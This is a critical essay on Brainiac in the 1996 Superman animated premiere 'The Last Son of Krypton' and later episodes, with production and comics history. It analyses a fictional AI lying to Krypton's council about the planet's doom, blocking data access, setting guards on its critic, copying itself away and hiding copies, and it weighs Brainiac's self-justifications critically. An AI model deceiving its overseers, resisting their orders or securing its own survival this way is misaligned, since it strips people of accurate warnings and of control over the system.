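# "The Last Son of Krypton" (1996): Brainiac as a deceptive, self-preserving AI

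## What the episode shows: how Brainiac's lie works

"The Last Son of Krypton" is the three-part story that opens *Superman: The Animated Series*, a Warner Bros. cartoon that ran on the American children's block Kids' WB until 2000. All three parts aired on 6 September 1996. Video Librarian's *Superman* describes them as a 90-minute special, and Petty (2026) notes in *5 Superman* that they later came out on home video as a single feature. Alan Burnett and Paul Dini wrote the script, Dan Riba directed part one, and Corey Burton voiced Brainiac.

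The story of Krypton's end was familiar long before 1996. The scientist Jor-El finds that his planet is about to explode, fails to convince its rulers, and sends his infant son Kal-El by rocket to Earth, where the boy grows up to be Superman. Burnett and Dini kept this story and added a reason for the rulers' disbelief. In their version, Brainiac is the artificial intelligence that monitors Krypton, advises its government and stores its knowledge, whereas in most comics the character is an alien or android villain from another planet. The government is a council of scientists, called the "Planetary Council" in Brainiac's dialogue and the "Science Council" in fan reference works.

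Part one takes place almost entirely on Krypton. In part two, a Kansas couple, the Kents, raise Kal-El as Clark Kent. He discovers his powers and his origin and moves to Metropolis. In part three, now known as Superman, he wrecks a battle suit that the businessman Lex Luthor has sold abroad, staging a theft to hide the sale. Brainiac does not appear in this adventure until the last scene.

### What Brainiac knows before the hearing

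Part one opens on a satellite bearing Brainiac's emblem in orbit over Krypton. Jor-El is finishing a five-month expedition in the far north. He sends a last probe deep under the ice, dislikes the readings, escapes from a monster and returns to his base, where Brainiac is already on the screen waiting for the data. *Superman* (2014), a scene-by-scene blog recap, quotes their exchange. Jor-El asks whether Brainiac has been spying on him with its satellites again, and Brainiac answers that the Council requires it to analyze his findings as soon as he has them. Jor-El grumbles that people don't like being spied upon. "Then why did they create me?" Brainiac replies. So the satellites watch Jor-El, but he transmits the readings himself, and he calls Brainiac a glutton after the screen goes dark.

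The scene plays as comic bickering, but it also shows that Brainiac has Jor-El's complete readings before Jor-El has gone through them at home. Missing data therefore can't excuse what Brainiac later tells the Council.

At home, Jor-El runs a holographic model of the planet, and the model blows up. Meanwhile his father-in-law, Sul-Van, who sits on the Council, warns Jor-El's wife Lara that her husband is ruining himself. He says colleagues avoid Jor-El in the hallways and nobody on the Council backs his theory. A second blog recap, *Recap* (2015), quotes Sul-Van's parting remark: "Unless Brainiac agrees with you, it's all over." An earthquake follows almost at once. The remark foreshadows the hearing, where the Council will ask Brainiac whether Jor-El has a case instead of weighing his case against Brainiac's.

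### The hearing

Jor-El tells the Council that a chain reaction is building in the planet's core and will eventually destroy Krypton. Channel Awesome's comic web review *Raiders of the Story Arc* includes clips from the scene. In the review's transcript, one member cries "Lunacy!", another says "Ask Brainiac", and a third agrees. Nobody in the quoted dialogue asks to see the readings.

Brainiac acknowledges Jor-El's hard work but says he is mistaken and attributes the quakes to "a slight polar shift". That phrase appears in both recaps, the clip transcript, and the plot summary in DC Animated Universe Wiki's *The Last Son of Krypton*. The same fan encyclopedia's *Brainiac* page has "temporary orbital shift", which is probably a slip of memory, and quotes no dialogue. Retellings also tend to make Brainiac sound harsher. The closer accounts describe a courteous correction, but Lawson (2011),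 in *Superman*, has it declare the findings "wildly inaccurate", and DC Animated Universe Wiki's *Science Council* has it call Jor-El delusional.

Brainiac's courtesy helps make the lie believable. Everyone on Krypton has felt the earthquakes, so Brainiac cannot deny them. It acknowledges both the earthquakes and Jor-El's diligence, but replaces the real cause, which demands action, with one that doesn't. Brainiac later admits to Jor-El that it knew the planet was doomed. Its statement is therefore deception in the full sense, because it causes the Council to believe something Brainiac knows to be false in order to get a result. As RobinIII puts it in *The Last Son of Krypton*, that result is time to transfer itself and its store of Kryptonian knowledge to a satellite before anyone can order it to help the population.

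It is harder to say how long Brainiac has been lying. In the Channel Awesome transcript, its line begins "As I've stated before", so it had already given the Council the same explanation at least once. But in Butler's synopsis in *Last Son of Krypton*, Brainiac alone heeds Jor-El's warning and uses the information solely to save itself, which would suggest that it learned the truth from him. If so, its earlier assurances may have been honest mistakes that it chose not to correct. Burnett and Dini leave this open, so only the statement at the hearing is certainly a lie.

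Jor-El answers, "He's wrong! He doesn't know!" A Council member retorts that there "isn't a square foot of this planet Brainiac doesn't know", and adds that Brainiac has served Krypton far better than upstart scientists with visions of the apocalypse. (The recaps give the first words slightly differently, to the same effect.) This is a reasonable reply to Jor-El's charge of ignorance, since an adviser with sensors everywhere and a long record of good service is unlikely to be ignorant. But if Brainiac does know every square foot of the planet, it can hardly have missed a chain reaction in the core, and its wrong answer was deliberate. A joke caption in the *Superman* recap has Jor-El working this out on the spot. By that evening he is telling Lara that Brainiac is lying. When she objects that "he's a machine", he says it is lying all the same and that he has to know why.

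The Council probably shares the assumption behind Lara's objection, though no one says so. Its members treat Brainiac as an instrument, which can be faulty but has no stake in what it reports. Years of accurate readings therefore seem like enough reason to trust him. They have no procedure for dealing with an adviser that knows the answer and chooses to give a different one.

### A rescue with one small ship

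Before the Council walks out, Jor-El proposes saving Krypton's entire population by sending everyone into the Phantom Zone, another dimension where Krypton keeps its criminals. People enter and leave the Zone using a projector, which someone has to work from outside. One person would therefore stay out of the Zone, take the projector to a habitable planet in a ship Jor-El has already built, and release everyone except the convicts.

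Jor-El's plan needs only one small ship, which avoids the problem that no fleet could evacuate a whole planet. The plan also explains an old oddity of the Superman story, that a man who foresaw the end of the world had a rocket with room for only one passenger.

When Jor-El proposes the Phantom Zone, the Council members think of its inmates. The *Superman* recap concedes that he has no real answer to this, though it points out that ordinary Kryptonians would vastly outnumber the prisoners. The members are already leaving as he explains that the stay would be temporary, and one of them calls him mad. We can't tell whether the plan could have worked, because the episode gives no figure for how quickly a projector could move a whole population. Nobody on the Council tries to find out, because they believe Brainiac's lie that the planet is only going through a polar shift. If that were true,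 staying would carry no danger and the Zone would mean living among dangerous criminals, so their choice is sensible given what they believe.

### How Brainiac protects the lie

That night Jor-El goes to Brainiac's main center and tells it from a console that he is only trying to find out why they disagree. "Human error, I'm afraid," Brainiac replies. Jor-El notices that Brainiac is blocking his access to the satellite communications data. Brainiac says it is temporarily relocating some security files. When Jor-El says he will try to work around the block, his console loses power.

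Jor-El goes down to the mainframe room and shoots his way in when a scanner denies him entry. While Brainiac recites the statute he is violating, he reads the terminal and learns what the satellites are for. Brainiac is copying its memory to one of them. Jor-El aims his gun at Brainiac, but lowers it when Brainiac reminds him that all record of Krypton would be lost with it. Brainiac says it lied mainly because an evacuation would be futile in the time remaining. When Jor-El asks how much time that is, Brainiac tells him they have only hours.

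Two guards then arrive in response to Brainiac's intruder alert. According to the second installment of the blog recap, *Superman* (2014), they recognize Jor-El and lower their weapons. "He's the intruder," Brainiac tells them. "Arrest him." While the guards exchange a surprised look, Jor-El pushes past them and steals a hoverbike. Brainiac tells the other patrols that Jor-El is armed and advises deadly force. It tracks him through the building, shoots down the bike after he has jumped off, and sends the guards after him again. He escapes through a broken window, slides down the outside of the tower and limps home bleeding from the mouth.

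Most of what Brainiac says in these scenes is true. "Human error" is a lie, but Jor-El is an armed intruder who has broken the statute. The excuse about relocating files is close to the truth, since Brainiac is moving all of them off the planet. After the hearing, it hardly needs to invent anything. It withholds the one fact that would explain Jor-El's behavior, and the guards, seeing a man with a gun in a room that has been broken into, draw the natural conclusion.

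Brainiac escalates as Jor-El gets closer to the evidence. While Jor-El merely disagrees, Brainiac is polite. When he asks for the satellite data, it makes an excuse, and when he tries to get around the excuse, it cuts the power. Once he has seen the transfer for himself, Brainiac needs him in custody or dead, because he can now accuse it of lying to save itself, not just of being wrong.

### Why nobody catches it

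Brainiac can do all this because Krypton has given one system several jobs that would ordinarily be kept separate as a safeguard. It gathers the planet's data, interprets them for the Council, and controls access to its own records. A Kryptonian who doubts its analysis has to ask Brainiac for the data to test it, and anyone who tries to get at the records by force faces guards that Brainiac directs.

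Still, Brainiac's control over information is not complete. Jor-El took the underground readings with his own probe and kept them. While he is out confronting Brainiac, his father-in-law, Sul-Van, goes through them in the family home. When Jor-El staggers in, Sul-Van has just admitted to Lara that the findings are hard to discount. Sul-Van thinks Jor-El is insufferable and has heard Brainiac's explanation, but he is partly persuaded after one evening with the readings, as he was not at the hearing. He still argues that sending the baby into space is madness. Any other member of the Council could presumably have read the same material.

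Darren Mooney, in *Superman* (2013), faults Jor-El for failing to persuade the Council. Sul-Van, a skeptic, changes his mind after a quick read of Jor-El's work, so Mooney argues that Jor-El only had to get the Council to look at it. Instead, he antagonizes its members so thoroughly that none of them bothers. Mooney calls him "defensive and adversarial", agrees with Sul-Van that he has an enormous ego, and notes how little he seems to care about the criminals in the Phantom Zone. Mooney grants that the Council has also come to rely too heavily on Brainiac.

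Jor-El does argue his case badly. He arrives at the hearing without an ally, presumably because he has long been making enemies, and he shouts. In the dialogue that the recaps quote, he goes from contradicting Brainiac to demanding that everyone enter a prison, and never asks a colleague to check the numbers. A more patient man might have won Sul-Van's vote by showing him the readings before the hearing.

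Mooney's account does not fully explain why the Council believes Brainiac, though. The call to "Ask Brainiac" comes before Jor-El loses his temper, and Sul-Van had already said that Brainiac's verdict would decide the matter. A charming Jor-El would have faced the same procedure and the same false answer. He would then have needed the members to trust their own reading of his figures over that of a system which, as far as they knew, had never misled them. Sul-Van's case supports Mooney in part, but it also counts against him here, because it shows that dislike of Jor-El was no obstacle once somebody opened the file. Jor-El's arrogance lost him a chance of a second opinion, but the Council's habit of not seeking one predated the quarrel, and Brainiac could rely on that habit whoever brought the warning.

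### Departure

By the time Sul-Van has read the data, only hours remain. The Phantom Zone plan is no longer possible, and the ship Jor-El built for it will instead carry one child to safety. Sul-Van raises more objections, then drives off as a decoy for the police to chase. Jor-El offers to recalculate the course so that Lara can go with the baby, at some risk, but she refuses and starts the launch sequence.

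At Brainiac's center, a guard reports that Jor-El has got past the cordon and that the patrols want instructions. "It doesn't matter anymore," Brainiac answers. "Farewell, Krypton." Its screen and the room go dark. The guards had thought they were protecting Krypton's central computer from a dangerous man, but Brainiac has finished copying itself and no longer needs them. The orbiting satellite breaks away. When an officer groans at yet another earthquake, Sul-Van, who is in custody, says that it is the last one. Kal-El's rocket clears the planet as Krypton breaks apart, then disappears into a wormhole with pieces of the planet falling in behind it.

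The story leaves Brainiac there for most of two episodes. After Superman has dealt with Luthor, the closing scene of part three returns to space, where a crew of aliens finds the satellite drifting and takes it aboard to study. According to the DC Animated Universe Wiki, before they can begin, the satellite sprouts metal tentacles, kills everyone on the ship and takes over the controls.

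## Why Brainiac lies: its stated reasons and its later conduct

Brainiac explains itself only once on Krypton, to an armed man who has just shot his way into its core. That conversation contains its whole defense, and the order of the lines matters.

### The confrontation

At the terminal, Jor-El accuses Brainiac of transmitting its memory to a satellite to save itself. Brainiac replies, "I must," and argues that it should be "saved above all" because it is the repository of all Kryptonian knowledge.

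Jor-El raises his gun and calls Brainiac a "self-righteous monster". Brainiac warns that if Jor-El stops it, not even a memory of Krypton will remain, and the planet's culture and glory "will be dust in the cosmos". Jor-El lowers the gun and asks why it lied. Brainiac answers that if the Council had known the truth, its members would "frantically put me to work calculating an evacuation plan", which would be "a futile gesture, given the time remaining". When Jor-El asks how much time that is, Brainiac says "Hours."

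While they talk, the lit panels in the chamber's walls and floor go dark a few at a time. According to the *Superman* recap, this shows how quickly Brainiac is leaving. The conversation therefore helps Brainiac whether or not it convinces Jor-El, because the transfer continues throughout.

### Does saving the archive require a lie?

Brainiac argues that whatever holds a civilization's knowledge should be saved before anything else, and that it should be saved first because it holds all of Krypton's knowledge.

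Nobody in the scene disputes that Brainiac holds Krypton's knowledge. Its claim that saving this knowledge comes first is a value judgment, and it has some force on a planet that is about to die, since a record is the best thing left if no one can escape. But the Council could have accepted this priority completely and still tried to save people second, so the claim doesn't justify telling the Council that the planet is safe.

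To justify the lie, Brainiac would also have to argue that honesty would have stopped the copying. The Council might have forbidden the transfer, but that seems unlikely, since its members trusted Brainiac above their own scientists and stood to lose the same archive. Or the evacuation work might have left Brainiac too little capacity to finish copying. DC Animated Universe Wiki gives this explanation, describing an evacuation plan as a distraction from saving the records. Brainiac never says so, and its conduct that night suggests it could handle several tasks at once. During the transfer, it argues with Jor-El, runs the building's security, directs the patrols and shoots down a hoverbike.

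Brainiac also treats saving Krypton's knowledge and saving itself as the same thing. When Jor-El accuses it of saving itself, it answers by talking about knowledge. The two may have been the same on Krypton, but in a later episode, "Stolen Memories", the planet's records are in a glowing orb that Superman carries out of Brainiac's exploding ship. Kryptonian knowledge, at least in that form, can outlast Brainiac, so a reason to save the archive isn't necessarily a reason to save Brainiac.

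### Was an evacuation futile?

Brainiac's reasoning is roughly that the Council would have ordered an evacuation plan if it had known the truth. No evacuation could succeed in the time remaining, so planning one would have wasted Brainiac's effort, and it was better to keep the Council ignorant. *Recap* describes this partly as a wish to avoid panic, but the only frantic people in Brainiac's line are the Council members giving it orders, and the harm it mentions is its own wasted work.

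The problem with Brainiac's explanation is the phrase "given the time remaining", which it uses only after it has misled the Council. More time remained when it lied than when it confessed, and that time was lost because of the lie.

That length of time depends on when Brainiac first knew, which Burnett and Dini never reveal. TV Tropes' *Superman The Animated Series S1 E1-3* says Brainiac learned the truth "weeks previously" and suggests that an honest warning then might have avoided the outcome. No dialogue in the recaps or in Channel Awesome's transcript mentions weeks. Brainiac had given its polar-shift explanation before the hearing, and *Recap* notes that the tremors had apparently been going on for a while, but neither detail shows that Brainiac knew the real cause at the time.

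Brainiac had Jor-El's complete data for at least a day before confessing. Jor-El transmits his last readings from the north before he goes home. *Recap* puts the hearing on the day after the earthquake at his house, and Brainiac confesses on the night of the hearing.

A day is far too little time to evacuate a planet by ship, but the Phantom Zone plan needs only the one ship Jor-El has already built and very little calculation. The *Superman* recap adds that the rocket can open a wormhole, so the people in the Zone might have spent only weeks there. Channel Awesome's critic reasonably asks why Brainiac couldn't devise a plan when Jor-El had one ready.

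Brainiac could still be right that there was no time, since we don't know how fast the projector works. But to support that claim, it would have to explain why Jor-El's Phantom Zone plan would fail, and it never mentions the Zone. It talks as though the Council would have had to start from nothing, although Jor-El had offered his plan at the hearing where Brainiac testified.

It also counts a rescue as futile unless it saves nearly everyone. On the last night, Jor-El saves one person with his ship and offers to try for two. The ship also carries a Phantom Zone projector, which Superman finds years later in the episode "Blasts from the Past", according to the DC Animated Universe Wiki. In *Superman*, Darren Mooney wonders why Jor-El and Lara don't escape into the Zone, and supposes that there isn't time. He is probably right, since the police are at the door, but Brainiac sent them. An honest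 warning at the hearing might have let Krypton put a few thousand people into the Zone and send the projector away with an adult pilot. They would have been a tiny fraction of the population, but the rescue would hardly have been futile to them.

Even if no one could have escaped, the Council might have wanted to try, or to let people know it was their last day, but Brainiac took that choice from them by lying.

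### Why Jor-El lowers the gun

Brainiac's appeal to Jor-El assumes that the transfer is unfinished, that no other full record of Krypton exists, and that the planet will die whatever Jor-El does. If so, shooting Brainiac would save nobody and destroy the only thing that could survive.

This is Brainiac's best argument, partly because Jor-El can accept it without agreeing that an archive matters more than people, or forgiving the lie. He only has to care whether anything of Krypton is left, and he does. The argument is also a threat, because Krypton keeps its memory in one place and Brainiac can hold it hostage.

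Jor-El gives in early, lowering the gun before he hears that only hours remain. For all he knows, the Council could still act, and Brainiac is the reason it won't. Shooting Brainiac would have been a poor way to change that, because it is the only witness the Council would believe. But he could have kept the gun up and let the transfer finish only if Brainiac told the Council the truth. We don't learn whether he thinks of this. By the time Brainiac has answered his two questions, the guards are behind him.

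The threat is also slightly false. Before the launch, Lara puts a small box in the rocket, and years later it shows the teenage Clark a recording of his parents describing their world. The recording could not replace an archive, but some memory of Krypton would have reached Earth without Brainiac.

### What Brainiac does to other worlds

"Stolen Memories", first broadcast on 2 November 1996, shows how Brainiac treats a planet that isn't about to explode. Bird Boy, in *Stolen Memories*, credits the script to Rich Fogel and the direction to Curt Geda, so a different writer is continuing Burnett and Dini's story.

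The fan encyclopedia page *Stolen Memories* gives the plot. Lex Luthor's company, LexCorp, scans the heavens and makes contact with Brainiac, which comes to Earth offering a peaceful exchange of information. It tells Superman that it, too, comes from Krypton, and that Jor-El saved it from the explosion. Since then it has traveled the universe storing the knowledge of countless worlds in orbs. It lets Superman touch Krypton's orb and invites him to join its travels. That night, more of the orb's memories come to him in a dream, including Brainiac's betrayal of his father. (Bird Boy's review says the dream shows Brainiac causing Krypton's destruction, which goes too far. It hid the danger and didn't create it.)

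Brainiac's story about Jor-El is a second lie, and this time it can't use a deadline as an excuse. From the other orbs, Superman learns that Brainiac destroys every planet it visits. When he confronts it, Brainiac says that only the knowledge was important, because that was "what I was programmed to collect and protect". Superman asks why it had to kill, and Brainiac answers that knowledge becomes more precious as fewer beings have it.

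Brainiac could say that Krypton's people were going to die anyway, but the worlds it destroyed later would have survived if it had stayed away. "Stolen Memories" therefore makes its argument that saving Krypton's people was futile look more like a convenient excuse than a real reason. If Brainiac gives no weight to the lives of a planet's people, it had no need to work out whether Krypton's could be saved.

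Mooney, in his *Superman* review of the episode, is a little disappointed by Brainiac's talk of preciousness, which reminds him of speculators who buy comics to lock them away and drive up the price. He would have preferred a more dispassionate motive. A living civilization keeps producing information, so a collector who destroys each one after recording it never has to return, and could in principle end up knowing everything. The DC Animated Universe Wiki credits Brainiac with both motives, but in the exchange that the fan pages quote, Brainiac mentions only scarcity.

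Mooney's version would also fit the rest of what Brainiac says about itself. If its purpose is to complete a collection, a world that keeps changing is a problem, and destroying it is a horrible but logical solution. Scarcity is an odder motive, because things are precious only to someone who values them, and Brainiac is killing everyone else who might.

### Literal obedience or disobedience?

These scenes support two readings of what went wrong with Brainiac. In one, it follows a badly specified purpose literally. The Kryptonians told it to collect and protect knowledge, but not that the knowledge was for them or that their lives came first. TV Tropes' *Superman The Animated Series S 1 E 8 Stolen Memories* takes this view. It lists the episode under "Gone Horribly Right" and says Brainiac was designed to collect and store knowledge "at all costs".

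Brainiac's own words, both the "I must" on Krypton and the appeal to its programming on Earth, support reading it as a literal-minded archivist. So does the dream, because the orb that exposes Brainiac contains a true record of its treachery. Brainiac had years to delete that record but left it alone, as such an archivist would. A machine that cared only about itself would probably have edited the archive before handing it to Jor-El's son.

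The phrase "at all costs" comes from TV Tropes. Brainiac claims only that its makers programmed it to collect and protect knowledge, and it is a proven liar with a motive to blame them. It also protects that knowledge badly by killing everyone else who has it. When Luthor's missiles hit the ship, Superman escapes with one orb, and the records of all the other worlds burn. If Brainiac had spared those worlds, their people would still have had their own copies.

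Jeremiah Lawson, in *Superman*, argues that Brainiac abandoned its purpose. He points out that in the premiere, Brainiac had no instruction to collect the knowledge of any planet except Krypton. If it had truly followed its programming, he writes, it would have helped the people evacuate. Instead it decided at some point that preserving itself, as the sum of Kryptonian culture, was better than serving the Kryptonians who had built it. After that, it could casually let other whole populations die.

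Lawson's strongest evidence is that Krypton built Brainiac to monitor the planet, as a Council member says at the hearing. A monitor that detects the end of the world but reports a polar shift has failed at its job, however its instructions are worded. Brainiac's remark about the evacuation plan also supports Lawson, because it shows that Brainiac knows what its makers would want from it and lies so that they won't ask.

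Brainiac never says it would refuse an order to plan an evacuation. It seems to assume it would have to obey, which would explain why it keeps the truth from the Council. A literal-minded machine might behave this way, following the rule that it must obey orders while making sure this one is never given. But a rebel might also lie rather than openly refuse, since refusing would have brought more people with guns.

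No one in the premiere recites Brainiac's instructions, so the episode can't settle what they were. Lawson infers from Brainiac's role that they required it to help the people, while the DC Animated Universe Wiki infers from its behavior that they ranked Krypton's knowledge above its people. I think Lawson has the better case for Brainiac's time on Krypton, but I would change it to allow for several duties. Brainiac had to monitor, advise and keep the records, and when these duties conflicted, it kept the one it preferred and dropped the others. It could do that and still believe it was following its program.

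### Is survival the means or the end?

On Krypton, Brainiac saves itself and the archive in a single transfer, so we can't tell which it cares about more. If the archive is what matters to it, survival is an instrumental goal, because Brainiac has to survive to protect the archive.

At the end of "Stolen Memories", the beaten Brainiac asks Superman to leave it behind and save the orbs. It is giving up less than it seems, because it has already copied its own program into the computers of Luthor's company during the exchange with him. The staff mistake the copy for alien code. One Brainiac will therefore survive whatever Superman does. With a line open to a large computer system, Brainiac backed up itself and not the orbs. Perhaps the orbs wouldn't fit, but this is the clearest sign in the 1996 episodes that it values its own survival at least as much as the archive's.

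Brainiac keeps hiding copies of itself. In "Ghost in the Machine" (1997), the copy in Luthor's computers traps him in a laboratory and forces him to build it a new body. TV Tropes notes that Brainiac also zaps Luthor in that episode without harming him. *Justice League Unlimited*, a later series set in the same world, explained this apparent slip in 2005. The blast had planted another copy in Luthor's body, where it lay hidden for years. Hidden copies would help Brainiac whether it wanted to survive or to finish a job, so their number is weak evidence for either motive.

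Brainiac's plans for its survival are more revealing. In "Divided We Fall" (2005), Luthor asks what it will do after it has recorded and destroyed everything on Earth. As the m0vie blog's *Justice League Unlimited* (2012) quotes the scene, Brainiac says it will repeat the process across the universe until it has all knowledge and nothing else exists. Luthor asks what comes after that. "Then my programming is complete," it answers. "My function is fulfilled." It has no plans beyond that, and Luthor has to suggest some. This suggests that Brainiac doesn't want survival for its own sake, since it would then surely have thought about what came next.

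"Twilight" (2003), an episode of *Justice League*, complicates this. Brainiac has already reached the limits of its programmed functions and, according to The A.V. Club's *Justice League*, uses Superman's DNA to evolve into a new life-form. It seems to have ambitions of its own here, two years before Luthor has to teach it some in "Divided We Fall". Fogel wrote "Twilight" and Dwayne McDuffie wrote "Divided We Fall", and they may have imagined Brainiac differently. Neither wrote the scene on Krypton, so their episodes are weak evidence of what Burnett and Dini had in mind. Still, McDuffie's exchange is the only one in which anyone asks Brainiac what its survival is for, and in its answer survival is a means to an end.

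## What the makers and critics say, and how the idea was reused

Burnett and Dini turned Brainiac into Krypton's computer 38 years after his first appearance. Otto Binder and Al Plastino introduced him in *Action Comics* #242, dated July 1958, as a bald, green-skinned humanoid who shrinks cities and carries them off in bottles, planning to repopulate the planet he rules with the people inside. One bottle holds Kandor, a city from Krypton, so the character was linked to Superman's lost home from the start.

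### From thief to machine

*Superman* #141 (1960) brought Brainiac closer to his role in the series. In that story, Kandor is the only city on Krypton that believes Jor-El's warning, and its people have already built a space ark when Brainiac steals the city. The theft ruins the rescue, but he doesn't lie about the danger as he does in the series.

Brainiac became a machine only in *Superman* #167 (February 1964), which revealed him as a robot that the Computer Tyrants of the planet Colu had built to spy on other worlds and invade them. DC said on the issue's letters page that it had made the change in deference to the Brainiac Computer Kit, a toy that Edmund Berkeley had put on sale before the comic character existed. The Tyrants, warier than Krypton's Council, limit their robot's intelligence to their own level so that he can't dominate them. They also send a boy along to pose as his son,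 so that strangers will take Brainiac for a trustworthy living scientist. In the 1996 story, by contrast, Brainiac deceives his own makers.

In 1983 Marv Wolfman and Gil Kane turned Brainiac into a living program with a skull-faced metal body. Three years later DC restarted its continuity, and the next Brainiac was Vril Dox, a scientist from Colu whose mind escapes execution and takes over a sideshow mentalist on Earth. The comics still used roughly that version in 1996, so Burnett and Dini weren't following current comics when they wrote Brainiac as a computer.

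The show's makers kept the artificial mind that survives by moving into new bodies, the habit of collecting from other worlds, and some connection with Krypton. They dropped Colu, and in "Stolen Memories" they replaced the bottles with orbs full of data. The orbs also change the character, because the 1958 Brainiac keeps Kandor's people alive since he has a use for them, while the one in the series wants only what the Kryptonians know and can let them die once it has a copy.

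### Burnett's idea, as Timm remembers it

The producers had a practical reason to rework Superman's enemies, because producer Bruce Timm found most of them dull. He told *Wizard* magazine in 1996 that he had gone through a Superman encyclopedia looking for villains and found the list "staggeringly dull", according to Davis's 2021 retrospective, *In the Shadow of the Bat*. Timm thought only the Parasite, Brainiac and Bizarro had any promise. In *Bruce Timm Interviewed*, he told Khoury and Khoury that even Brainiac looked dull on the page, so the designers asked themselves what Jack Kirby, a comics artist famous for his fantastic machinery, would have done with him. The satellite that carries off Krypton's records is a gadget from a Kirby comic, which Timm turned upside down after the team had spent a long time trying to design one.

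Making Brainiac Kryptonian "was all Alan Burnett's idea," Timm told CBR in 2021. He had resisted it at first, as the sort of purist who complains that Spider-Man should build his web-shooters and not grow them. In another interview that year, for CinemaBlend's *Why Superman*, he recalled changing his mind quickly once he asked himself why Brainiac couldn't be from Krypton.

Timm said in both interviews that Brainiac is "basically Siri" for a whole planet. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, fifteen years after the broadcast, and Timm told CBR that Burnett hadn't used the word. The comparison is evidence of how one of the producers saw the idea in 2021, but not that anyone in 1996 was thinking about digital assistants or meant the episode as a warning about them. It is also loose, since Siri never had a planet's sensors and guards at its disposal, though it does fit the way Kryptonians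 question Brainiac out of habit.

Timm also recalls that the pitch already had a machine that knows Jor-El is right and is preparing its own getaway, so by his account the lie and the escape were part of the idea from the beginning. He told CinemaBlend that Brainiac was the Kryptonians' "robot slave" but had "sinister motives of his own". This fits Lawson's view that Brainiac abandoned its purpose better than the view that it was an archivist taking its instructions too literally.

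Timm was recalling a colleague's pitch a quarter of a century later, after making many more episodes in which Brainiac destroys worlds. Those episodes may have influenced his memory of the pitch when he told CBR about "a bigger plan beyond" the escape.

Burnett's published remarks bear only indirectly on Brainiac. His long 2023 conversation with Brandon Keaton, *Up to Bat with Alan Burnett*, is mostly about Batman. In it he describes a rule from that series: the writers always tried to give a villain a reason for turning out as he did, except for the Joker. If he brought the rule to *Superman*, it would help explain why Brainiac gets to argue its case while a gun is pointed at it. The DVD commentary for part one, which Burnett and Dini recorded with Timm, director Dan Riba and art director Glen Murakami, is the more direct place to look. Maurice Cobbs lists it in his 2005 review of the discs,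 *Superman*, along with another commentary by the three producers for "Stolen Memories".

Spending the entire first episode on Krypton also left room to develop Brainiac's story. Timm told CBR that Batman's origin is a single incident that takes about six minutes of screen time, but Superman's is an epic. Setting the whole episode on another planet would show viewers at once that they weren't watching the Batman series again. An episode of that length needs more than a scientist whom nobody believes, and Brainiac gives Jor-El an opponent and a secret to uncover.

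### A voice with nothing wrong

Corey Burton auditioned for nearly every part, including Superman and Luthor. When they came to Brainiac, Timm asked for a cold voice and gave a rough imitation of it. Burton immediately recognized it as Vic Perrin's voice from *The Outer Limits*, and Timm told CBR that this was exactly the voice he had in mind.

Perrin was the unseen narrator of that 1960s science-fiction anthology. He opened each episode by calmly telling viewers that nothing was wrong with their television set and that he was now controlling it. That makes him a fitting model for Brainiac, who tells Krypton's people that nothing is wrong with the ground. Timm mentions only the coldness, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

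Timm had used the same approach before. Burnett told Keaton that when Michael Ansara recorded Mr. Freeze for the Batman series, Timm kept asking for "less emotion" until the voice was almost a monotone. The flat voice covers Freeze's grief, but it helps Brainiac lie. People expect an instrument to sound even, so Burton can deliver "a slight polar shift" and "Farewell, Krypton" in much the same tone, and neither viewers nor the Council get a vocal cue that the first line is a lie.

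### What the critics praise, and what they don't

Davis is the most enthusiastic critic. He calls the new Brainiac the "HAL 9000 of Krypton" and the change "simply brilliant", yet so obvious that he wonders why it took over thirty-five years. He thinks the change simplifies a character whose history had been complicated by repeated reboots. It also makes the last active part of Superman's home planet his enemy.

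SlashFilm's *Why Superman* makes a similar case, that Brainiac's origin now parallels Clark Kent's. Clark escapes the dying Krypton because his parents gave up their lives for him, while Brainiac escapes by giving up everyone else's. The article overstates the novelty when it says the Brainiac of the comics had no relation to Superman or his origin, since Kandor had connected them from 1958 onward. *Superman*, a review on the site RazorFine, says more accurately that the Kryptonian computer is tied much closer to Jor-El and his son than the collector of cities had been.

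SlashFilm also likens Brainiac to Skynet, the military computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Davis's comparison to HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fits this episode better, because on Krypton Brainiac mostly has to keep people calm rather than attack them. HAL is a trusted colleague with a spotless record who keeps a secret from the crew and reports a fault that nobody can find. Cobbs is careful to call Brainiac only a "complicit accessory" to the planet's destruction, and counts this among the liberties that leave the core of the Superman myth intact.

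*Superman*, a review on the film site Moria, gives the story three stars. The reviewer finds the new origin interesting and likes that the Council now has a reason to dismiss Jor-El, but faults the Krypton scenes for turning into unnecessary action sequences, citing the monster in the ice cave, Jor-El's flight from the authorities and the vehicle chase.

The criticism of the monster is fair, since the episode would lose nothing without it. The flight is easier to defend because it shows how much power the Kryptonians have given Brainiac, though the chase could have been shorter.

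### Did the comics take it up?

CinemaBlend reports that parts of this Brainiac later appeared in the comics, but doesn't specify which. Geoff Johns and Grant Morrison are the writers most likely to have used them, though the evidence for Johns differs considerably from the evidence for Morrison.

*Grant Morrison explains his Man of Steel* (Los Angeles Times, 2008) excerpts a 2008 interview in which Morrison lists the sources behind the comic *All-Star Superman*. Brainiac doesn't appear in that book because he had been the main villain in an earlier one, *Earth 2*. Had he appeared, Morrison says, "we'd have used Brainiac's Kryptonian origin from the animated series". The interview documents the series' influence, but on a story Morrison never wrote.

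A few years later Morrison did write a Brainiac story, which ended in *Action Comics* #8. Its listing in CLZ's *The Collector of Worlds*, a comics database, gives an April 2012 release date and advertises an "all-new Brainiac". Early in the story Clark dreams of Krypton's last moments, in which the artificial intelligence that controls the planet wakes its robots to preserve Kryptonian culture. The villain later explains that he began on Colu and has had a different name on each world, including Brainiac 1.0 on Krypton and the internet on Earth.

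Given the 2008 remark, it is reasonable to think the animated series inspired that dream. Morrison also kept Colu and put Kandor back in its bottle, blending old and new. DC soon replaced this standard account with the origin in *Superman* #23.2, where Brainiac is a scientist from Colu who sets out to save worlds from invaders after losing his own.

The villain of Johns's five-part "Brainiac" (2008), made with the artist Gary Frank, is an alien rather than a Kryptonian computer. Penguin Random House's description of the collected edition, *Superman*, calls him a "cold and callous alien obsessed with the control of knowledge" who once went to war with Krypton. Johns also stressed that Brainiac is an alien in ComicMix's *Geoff Johns on the Return of Brainiac in Action Comics*. For him, the character shows Superman what he might have become without an upbringing on Earth. A computer from Superman's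 own planet would suit that reading less well.

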